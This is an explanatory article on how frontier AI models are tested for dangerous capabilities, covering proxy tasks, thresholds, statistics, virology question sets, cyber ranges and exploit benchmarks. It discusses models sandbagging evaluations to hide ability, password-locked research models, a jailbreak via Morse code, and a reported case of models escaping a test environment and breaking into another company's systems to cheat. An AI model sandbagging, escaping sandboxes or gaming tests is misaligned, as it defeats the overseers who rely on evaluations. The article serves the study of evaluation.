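# Dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI: behavioural, fine-tuning, interpretability and automated methods compared

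## What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks, and four ways to answer it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do something that would cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers or carry out AI research on its own. The models tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and code and can take actions when other software connects them to a computer or the internet. AI companies run these evaluations on their most capable models, called frontier models, and give some outside groups access to do the same. The results affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. Some companies compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or hold a model back.

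The practice dates from 2023. An early record is METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), a post of 17 March about its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, told Asterisk magazine in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that someone should check whether potentially dangerous systems are safe before companies build them, and certainly before the systems get access to the internet. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed making such tests a regular part of training and releasing frontier models, and listed nine dangerous capabilities to look for. METR has since played down its own part in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describing the GPT-4 and Claude tests as "informal pilots"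 and rejecting the word "audit".

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do under conditions that bring out its best performance, whether or not it normally does it. Its propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model has the knowledge, while other tests assess whether it will continue to refrain.

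Evaluators examine a model's knowledge separately from its restraint because restraint can fail. A user may find a way around it, or a thief may copy the model and train it away. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Combining knowledge and restraint in one score also misleads, as does measuring only one of them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, points out that a score for hazardous knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to share it, while a refusal rate alone understates the risk from a model that declines most requests but gives usable instructions in the few it answers.

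An evaluation also needs a definition of what a model "can do". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so for some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability, so it may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that the model would show only after a little further training. That suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers and controls who may train it, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download has to count those abilities too.

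### What is under test

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage, including knowledge the developer might have preferred to leave out, because nobody can fully vet that much text. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input and stay the same from one conversation to the next. When the model processes a particular text, it computes further numbers, called activations, which depend on that text.

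The second stage is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, either on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding success (reinforcement learning). It turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests, but it keeps the underlying knowledge. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, a growing body of work indicates that many techniques meant to make models harmless only hide capabilities, which users can often recover with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. This weakness was discovered only after the system's release.

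When a model refuses a question, evaluators learn little about whether it could have answered, so they prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals of dangerous requests removed.

Users usually interact with a system that combines a model with filters, which block some inputs and outputs, and often a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The filters can make the system look less able than the model inside it, and the scaffold can make it more able. An evaluator has to be clear about whether they are testing the model or the system.

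### Four steps

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps.

1. State the risk. The evaluator names the harm and a measure of it, which may be a plain yes or no or a quantity, such as the number of hidden flaws a model plants in a company's code each month.
2. Choose a proxy task. This is a safe or simpler task that the evaluator uses in place of the dangerous one.
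3. Elicit performance. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full performance on a task, by prompts, tools, computing time, training or changes to its internals.
4. Extrapolate. From the result on the proxy task the evaluator estimates how the model would do on the real one.

An invented example shows the steps. The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities includes self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its developer's computers, earns money, rents computing power and runs other AI systems there. Suppose the worry is that the model will run copies of itself. To do that it must, among other things, install a language model on an empty server and get it to run, so the evaluator makes this the proxy task. Inside a sealed test network, the model gets an empty server and a small, harmless model to install as a stand-in for its own weights. For elicitation, the evaluator uses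 the helpful-only version, adds a scaffold with a command line, rewrites the instructions after watching where the model gets stuck, and allows twenty attempts. All twenty fail. The evaluator extrapolates that a model that cannot install a small model with this much help could not keep copies of itself running in the outside world, where it would also have to find money and avoid detection.

The conclusion depends heavily on that last step. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer must show before arguing from failed proxy tasks that a system is incapable of catastrophe. Causing a catastrophe must require the ability to do the proxy task. The testers must have thought of the strategies that users, or the model, would actually try. Their elicitation, which in this argument includes fine-tuning the model on the task, must reliably bring out the ability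 if the model has it. And the model must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as people modify it. The invented case can be challenged on several of these points. For example, a model with money could pay a person to set up the server, and somebody might publish a better scaffold a month after release.

A success would also have needed careful interpretation. If the model had installed the copy on its third attempt, the evaluator would know that it can install a model on a server, but would still know little about whether it could survive on its own.

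The elicitation effort a test needs depends on the threat, and Redwood Research separates two cases. If the concern is human misuse, the testers need to be at least as skilled and well staffed as the people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists. If the concern is that the model itself might do worse in the test than in use, extra staff don't guarantee adequate elicitation, and the evaluator needs some way to show that the model is performing near its limit.

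### Why success and failure carry different weight

If a model completes a task once, under fair conditions and not by luck, it can do the task, even if it later fails. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. A test score by itself therefore gives a lower bound on capability, which is a level the model can at least reach. Deciding that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to do harm requires an upper bound, which is a level it cannot exceed under stated conditions.

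Chance is the simplest reason why a failure can mislead. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that could install the copy on one attempt in 200 would fail all twenty attempts about nine times in ten. Twenty straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 14%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a similar theorem: for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety at the chosen threshold, however varied the prompts.

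More attempts reduce this error, but they don't help if the evaluator hasn't thought of the right technique. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a capability the model had before the research community knew about it. An honest evaluation of GPT-3 at its release would have accurately scored its performance on the prompts used but underestimated what the model could do.

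Researchers disagree about how far evaluations can go towards establishing an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish one within the current paradigm, and count this as a fundamental limitation. Redwood Research, on the other hand, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach in a particular deployment. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Redwood's bound depends on both the score and an argument that the elicitation was good enough, and the same essay calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". They still differ on whether such an argument can be strong enough to rely on. The *Singapore Consensus* took the cautious side in 2025, judging that current tests are not yet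 sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Sandbagging and the password-locked model

A score can also be too low because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in an evaluation to hide that ability. A model might sandbag because its developer trained it to, much as Volkswagen built cars that hid their emissions from inspectors, or because it has worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions on it. Researchers use the word loosely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes a well-known experiment in which the instructions told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when told to, but not that it would decide to do so itself. A model can also underperform without sandbagging. Even a helpful-only model may keep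 some aversion to harmful tasks, or may imitate how a person would do a task when it has better methods of its own.

Sandbagging is hard to study outside controlled experiments because an evaluator who suspects it does not know the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this with the password-locked model, a research model trained to perform badly unless a password is present. They fine-tuned a capable model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained the password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it did not. In one version, a coding model with seven billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) learned to write code as poorly as a model with one billion unless it saw the password. The researchers can measure what the model can do by supplying the password. They can then apply an elicitation method without using the password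 and measure how much of the lost performance it recovers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study that used password-locked models, acknowledges that they are an imperfect stand-in. A password-locked model follows a rule its developers trained into it, whereas the concern is that a model might underperform to serve a goal of its own.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof does not show that any real model could keep up an exact imitation, and an inexact one may leave traces.

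### The four approaches

Evaluators have four broad methods, all of which the 2023 proposal mentioned. The methods differ in what the evaluator observes or changes, and therefore in how much access to the model they require. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. Developers have white-box access to their own models, while outside evaluators often get only black-box access. A company can also offer outside evaluators some of the deeper tools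 through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

| Approach | What the evaluator observes or changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Observes outputs: answers, actions, or how well people do with the model's help | Black-box, preferably to a helpful-only version with filters off |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the weights, then observes outputs again | White-box, or a controlled interface for training |
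| Interpretability | Reads activations, or changes them while the model runs | Grey-box for a limited view; white-box for full reading and intervention |
| Automated testing | Changes who does the testing: software or another model writes, runs or grades the tests | Whatever the automated method needs |

Behavioural testing, the default method, measures a model's performance on a task. Fine-tuning methods also measure task performance, but alter the model first. Interpretability methods examine what happens inside a model, because its outputs do not reveal how it produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models can give the same outputs for the same inputs but carry out radically different computations.

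Automation can be used in each of the other three methods. A program can put ten thousand questions to a model and have a second model mark the answers, or it can launch a series of fine-tuning runs. Interpretability researchers already use language models to describe in plain language the patterns they find in another model's activations.

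## From a threat to a test: choosing tasks, baselines and thresholds

Whichever method they use, evaluators first have to decide what to test, and they usually work backwards from a harm. They write a threat model, which sets out the steps an actor would have to take to cause that harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each capability threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also keeps a threat model for each area of risk and uses it to set measurable thresholds.

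Developers test for only some imaginable harms. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing means, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

### Actors and bottlenecks

The threat model has to name an actor because the same model helps some people much more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures the actor climbing a ladder towards a harm. A novice starts near the bottom, while a state laboratory already has experts, equipment and materials. AI can supply some of the missing rungs, such as advice on a failed experiment, but not others, such as enriched uranium. An evaluator who hasn't named the actor can't tell which rungs are missing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*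 (2026) finds that many companies' thresholds don't make clear whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

The evaluator then lists the steps to the harm and looks for bottlenecks, the steps where the actor is currently stuck. This saves a lot of work, because if a bottleneck is necessary and the model doesn't help with it, the actor still can't complete that path, however good the model is at everything else.

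Finding the bottlenecks takes judgement, mostly from specialists who study past cases, and companies explain little about how they do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make "a compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models and that no untested threat model carries substantial risk. The reviewers gave the developer 25% for the precision of its method because it did not explain how it would make that case or identify the bottlenecks.

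How much of the path to test depends on how close the model seems to be to the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. It uses mostly automated tests and takes days.
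- A bottleneck assessment tests the particular abilities that would get the actor past a sticking point. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying.
- A threat simulation assessment has people, or the model itself, work through a large part of the path using safe substitutes. It depends less on having guessed the bottleneck correctly, but it costs too much to run on every model.

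### A biological and a cyber example

The table applies the design to two threats. The biological actor comes from the Frontier Model Forum's description of company frameworks, and the cyber threat comes from OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. In Help Net Security's paraphrase (*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The baselines and the results fixed in advance are invented for illustration.

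| Decision | Biological example | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with a basic technical background | The model itself, with little or no human guidance |
| Harm | Release of a dangerous pathogen | Serious damage to a well-protected organisation's systems |
| Steps | Plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, release | Find a flaw, get in, gain wider permissions, move between machines, do the damage |
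| Bottleneck | Hands-on laboratory skill | Finding an unknown flaw and linking the stages without an expert |
| Proxy task | Novices carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help | The model attacks a sealed test network containing flaws that nobody has published |
| Baseline | Novices with only the internet; trained laboratory staff | Existing automated tools; professional security testers |
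| Result that counts as crossing | Novices with the model succeed at least half as often as the trained staff | The model completes the whole attack once without a hint |

The biological example uses a laboratory procedure because written advice may not work in the laboratory. CSIS reports that non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multistage task. An evaluator who had tested only protocol writing would have concluded that the bottleneck was gone.

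The trained staff are a reference for how much skill the real task needs. The Frontier Model Forum calls expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but adds that this assumes novices well below expert level would not be dangerous enough to matter. The invented threshold of half the expert rate leaves some margin in case that assumption is wrong.

One success is enough in the cyber test because an automated attacker can retry with little effort. The evaluator still needs a detailed scenario from which to build the network. In a separate report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact, then identify the stages where AI would make a significant difference.

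### Choosing a proxy of the right difficulty and breadth

A proxy task is useful only if performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous task. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of people. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of an intelligence test that works well on humans but on which a dog scores zero, partly because it can't read. A test can also overstate ability. A person who can answer hard virology questions has probably spent years in a laboratory, but a model may have learned the answers from text alone.

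A proxy that is too easy raises false alarms. Many students can pass an undergraduate biology test but few could make a weapon, so a pass does not show that a model is dangerous. Even a realistic trial can be too easy, because the organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Evaluators can check the difficulty by giving the task to people first. If unaided novices pass, the task does not include the bottleneck.

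A proxy task that is too hard gives warning too late. If the only cyber test is a complete attack on a hardened network, the model will already be dangerous when it first succeeds. Developers therefore also test for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear earlier. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this gives reliable warning. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability might be shorter than the time between two evaluations, or a single improvement might produce both at once. Tasks of graded difficulty, with credit for partial progress, make a surprise less likely, unless the ability comes from a breakthrough that skips the easier stages.

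A proxy that is too narrow misses other routes to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of whether it can think up new biological threats but may still help an attacker in other ways. Attackers may also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical detail, when neither would pass the test alone. According to CSIS, the models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026 went outside the test altogether, escaping their isolated environment and breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat.

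### Marginal risk and absolute capability

A baseline lets the evaluator separate what the model can do from how much risk it adds. Absolute capability is how well the model performs, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk under a chosen baseline.

Suppose that in the biological test 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 14% with the best model already on the market, and 16% with the new model. Trained staff succeed 70% of the time. Novices with the new model are far below the threshold of 35%, which is half the staff's rate. The new model adds six percentage points over the internet alone, but only two over the best existing model.

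The evaluator still has to convert these differences in success rates into risk. If criminals make *n*₀ attempts a year without the model, with success probability *p*₀, and *n*₁ attempts with it, with success probability *p*₁, the model adds *n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀ successful attacks a year. With 100 attempts a year, a rise from 10% to 16% adds six successes. If the model also leads to 50 more attempts a year, it adds 14. A trial that measures only the success rate would miss more than half of that increase.

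The argument for basing thresholds on marginal risk is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models that anyone can download, and judges the added risk minimal when such a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also criticises most evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with what is already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal thresholds where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

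But the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises novices' success rate by no more than three percentage points over the best available model. If each new model adds two points, all of them pass. After eleven releases, the novices in the example would succeed 36% of the time, above the 35% threshold, although no developer had broken the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, crediting Alaga and Chen, and finds that developers do not share a common baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

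An absolute threshold does not drift in this way. It is also cheaper to test, since the evaluator can often compare the model with a fixed standard and skip the control group. But it can flag an ability that has been freely available for years. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, such thresholds also use capability as a stand-in for risk without accounting for how likely or severe the harm would be.

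A baseline without any AI avoids much of the drift while still measuring what AI adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends this comparison and warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to build the baseline by first estimating every step of the scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimating the change they make. This comparison can still overstate the effect of one release, because the measured increase includes help that older models already gave. A developer can correct for that by also reporting the comparison with existing models. An absolute threshold is more natural for scenarios in which humans lose control of the model, because they have no risk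 without AI to subtract.

### Fixing the result in advance

Company frameworks state their thresholds in words, so someone has to decide what test result would meet each one. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework sets thresholds without discussing evaluation details. The wording of those thresholds may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

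The evaluator should decide which result would settle the question before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a worrying score. In preregistration, the team writes down its questions, test procedure, scoring rules and statistical analysis before it starts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists further details that define a test, including the model's exact version, its tools and its computing budget. It also separates the criterion from the metric. The criterion might be that a written plan would work in practice, while the metric is the share of its steps that a grader marks correct. A plan can score 95% on that metric and still fail because of one wrong step.

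The Frontier Model Forum sees a drawback in preregistration, since evaluators often find flaws in a new test only while running it. A team can address this by recording what it changed and why, then repeating the test on tasks it has not yet used.

The plan also needs a rule for unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI said in a preliminary assessment that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its Astra model, according to Help Net Security. A developer that has not decided beforehand how to respond to such a result will have to decide under pressure to release the model.

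### How many attempts are enough

Small tests often leave the result unclear. Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker with seven tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

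The limit falls slowly as the test grows. For larger tests, it is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of failures without a success. It takes 59 straight failures to get the limit below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%.

Now suppose the model succeeds three times in ten. The observed rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.7% to 65%. At the lower end, a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. (The calculation for 30 failures puts the whole 5% on one side, because only the upper limit matters there.)

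If the evaluator had fixed the threshold at a true success rate of 20%, the results would read as follows.

| Result | 95% limit or interval | Compared with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | At most 9.5% | Below |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65% | Unclear |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Above |

A measured score can also be below a threshold when the true value is above it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 counts as acceptable because the threshold is 0.25. If 0.18 were a success rate from 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 27%, so the true rate could be above 25%.

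All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and the success rate is constant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that confidence intervals are sensitive to both assumptions. Suppose the 30 failures came from ten attempts at each of three tasks, and the model always does the same thing when it repeats a task. The evaluator then has only three independent results, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 63%.

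Using 30 different questions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that test writers usually word each question only one way, and that the same people or process produce all the questions. A model that does badly with one writer's style may therefore do badly on every question. The interval also doesn't account for better prompts or tools than the test used.

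### Two objections

Burden considers the focus on "dangerous capabilities" a mistake. He argues that most abilities can be dangerous in some use. Writing malicious software, for example, uses ordinary programming skill, which defenders also need. People have many of these abilities and mostly do not use them to hurt anyone, so he would rather study the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. Harm can also come from a lack of ability, as when a medical system treats some groups of patients badly.

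A threat model answers part of this. CSIS, for instance, calls a skill dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Under that definition, the evaluator tests programming in a particular use by a particular actor. The point about incentives is strong for a model acting on its own, but much weaker for misuse, where a human supplies the intention. Burden is right about the medical system. A developer that ran only dangerous-capability evaluations would miss that harm.

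Jo and Wilson object that a score means little without a theory of what a capability is. Reporting the percentage of correct answers assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random noise. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, instead accounts for each question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with *b* = 0 and a 12% chance on one with *b* = 3. When Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

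The paper considers two replies. The first is that developers need quick, simple scores to guide their work. Jo and Wilson accept such scores as long as people state the assumptions behind them. The second is that a test should be judged by how well it predicts real-world events, regardless of the theory behind it. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters, but answer that an explicit theory makes clear what the score is supposed to predict. This argument is especially strong for catastrophic harms, because evaluators can't wait for a series of disasters to find out whether their tests predicted them.

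The bottleneck method already relies on a theory of this kind. Jo and Wilson describe models of skill in which a person needs all of several skills to answer a question, and others in which any one is enough. A bottleneck test assumes that the actor needs every step. If the actor could hire someone for the difficult step, buy the result or use a different model, they could still succeed even if the tested model failed. The threat model should therefore list possible substitutes for each step.

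## Behavioural tests: questions, agent tasks and trials with people

The quickest way to test whether a model could help someone past a bottleneck is to ask it questions about that step. A test resembles the real threat more closely if the evaluator gives the model a computer and a task, and more closely still if people attempt the task with the model's help. More realistic tests are slower to run and harder to repeat on the next model.

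### Question sets

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it next time, is an essential skill that a textbook alone can't teach. A VCT question describes an experiment in the necessary detail and asks which factors the researcher should change and which don't matter, according to a speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

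Virologists wrote and reviewed the VCT questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model that took the test. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures practical knowledge relevant to misuse but not the ability to carry out an attack. Hindustan Times reports 322 questions. The Beam report describes a version with 279, of which 172 need images and so can't be used to test a model on text alone.

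SecureBio gave three dozen leading experts portions of the test that matched their fields, and they averaged 22%. METR (2026) reports that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Strict marking can produce low scores even from people who know a lot. Suppose a question lists five factors, and an answer counts only if the test-taker judges all five correctly. If the judgements are independent, an expert who is right about each factor 74% of the time would score 22%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 59%. In this invented example, the model's score is well over twice the expert's, although it judges each factor correctly only somewhat more often.

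By late 2026 the best models scored about as high as that invented one. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters off scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on VCT-v2, an updated version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts are less likely to explain the original score. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the score, which therefore measures what the model knows and not what an ordinary user could get from it.

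A model can reach such a score and still be a poor guide in the laboratory. The expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed that something went wrong, worked out which details matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice looking at a flask of dying cells has to do this alone, then decide whether the model's reply makes sense and carry it out by hand, perhaps several times over several weeks. Even on the written test, novices miss out on much of the model's knowledge. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices using language models scored 28% on the VCT, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

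Question sets were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that knew less virology than a virologist was unlikely to give a novice a virologist's abilities, and METR notes in its post that companies could use such results to help rule out risk. Now that models beat the experts on most of these tests, a high score doesn't settle whether a model could give a novice those abilities. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all the expert scores on question sets, but its results on longer tasks, though strong, were less conclusive.

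One response is to make the questions more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that start from raw experimental data. Many existing tests use charts and images that researchers chose for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. BioBasicsBench tests only whether a model can interpret this messy evidence after somebody else has collected it.

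### Simulated networks

In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and a set of tools, then check what it has achieved by the end. The simplest cyber version is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, used these challenges on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

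Each of these challenges tests one skill. A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, tests whether the model can link those steps.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The model has to survey the network, exploit weak points, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps and grouped them into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far the model got even if a run stalls. The model uses a fairly standard scaffold with the usual security-testing tools. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

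Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this wide in the newer one's favour would still occur by chance almost one time in five, because each had only ten attempts. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, since the earlier version could not complete it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a developer can improve capability in this way without releasing a new model.

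The earlier failure on Cooling Tower was also easy to misread. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the office systems that come first, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part. Evaluators need to check where a run stopped before deciding which ability the model lacked.

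Both of AISI's ranges also leave out obstacles that a real attacker could face. The attacker already has access to the network, nobody is defending it, much of the usual defensive software is absent, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say for sure how the model would do against a well-defended one.

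Some evidence suggests that defences would matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of short evasion challenges, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. If evasion is the limiting factor for an attacker on a monitored network, a range without monitoring would show a large jump in ability that makes much less difference in practice. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

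### Exploit benchmarks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is a bottleneck for many attackers, because getting from crashing a program to controlling the computer takes much more work. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test this step.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the model receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must then run its own code with privileges it shouldn't have. To prove it has done so, it must retrieve a flag, newly generated for each environment, that it can reach only by running such code. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in.

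Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to scoring this as pass or fail, because that doesn't show how far the failing models got. They divide the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control of memory inside a protected area, extend that control beyond the area, and take over the program. A program with fixed rules checks each capability. To test whether the model's exploit can read memory, for example, the checker puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The number changes each round, so a model can't pass by claiming success or memorising an answer.

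| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) | 41 flaws in V8 |
| Help given | An input that triggers the flaw | The patch that fixed the flaw |
| Standard defences | Off for the headline result | On |
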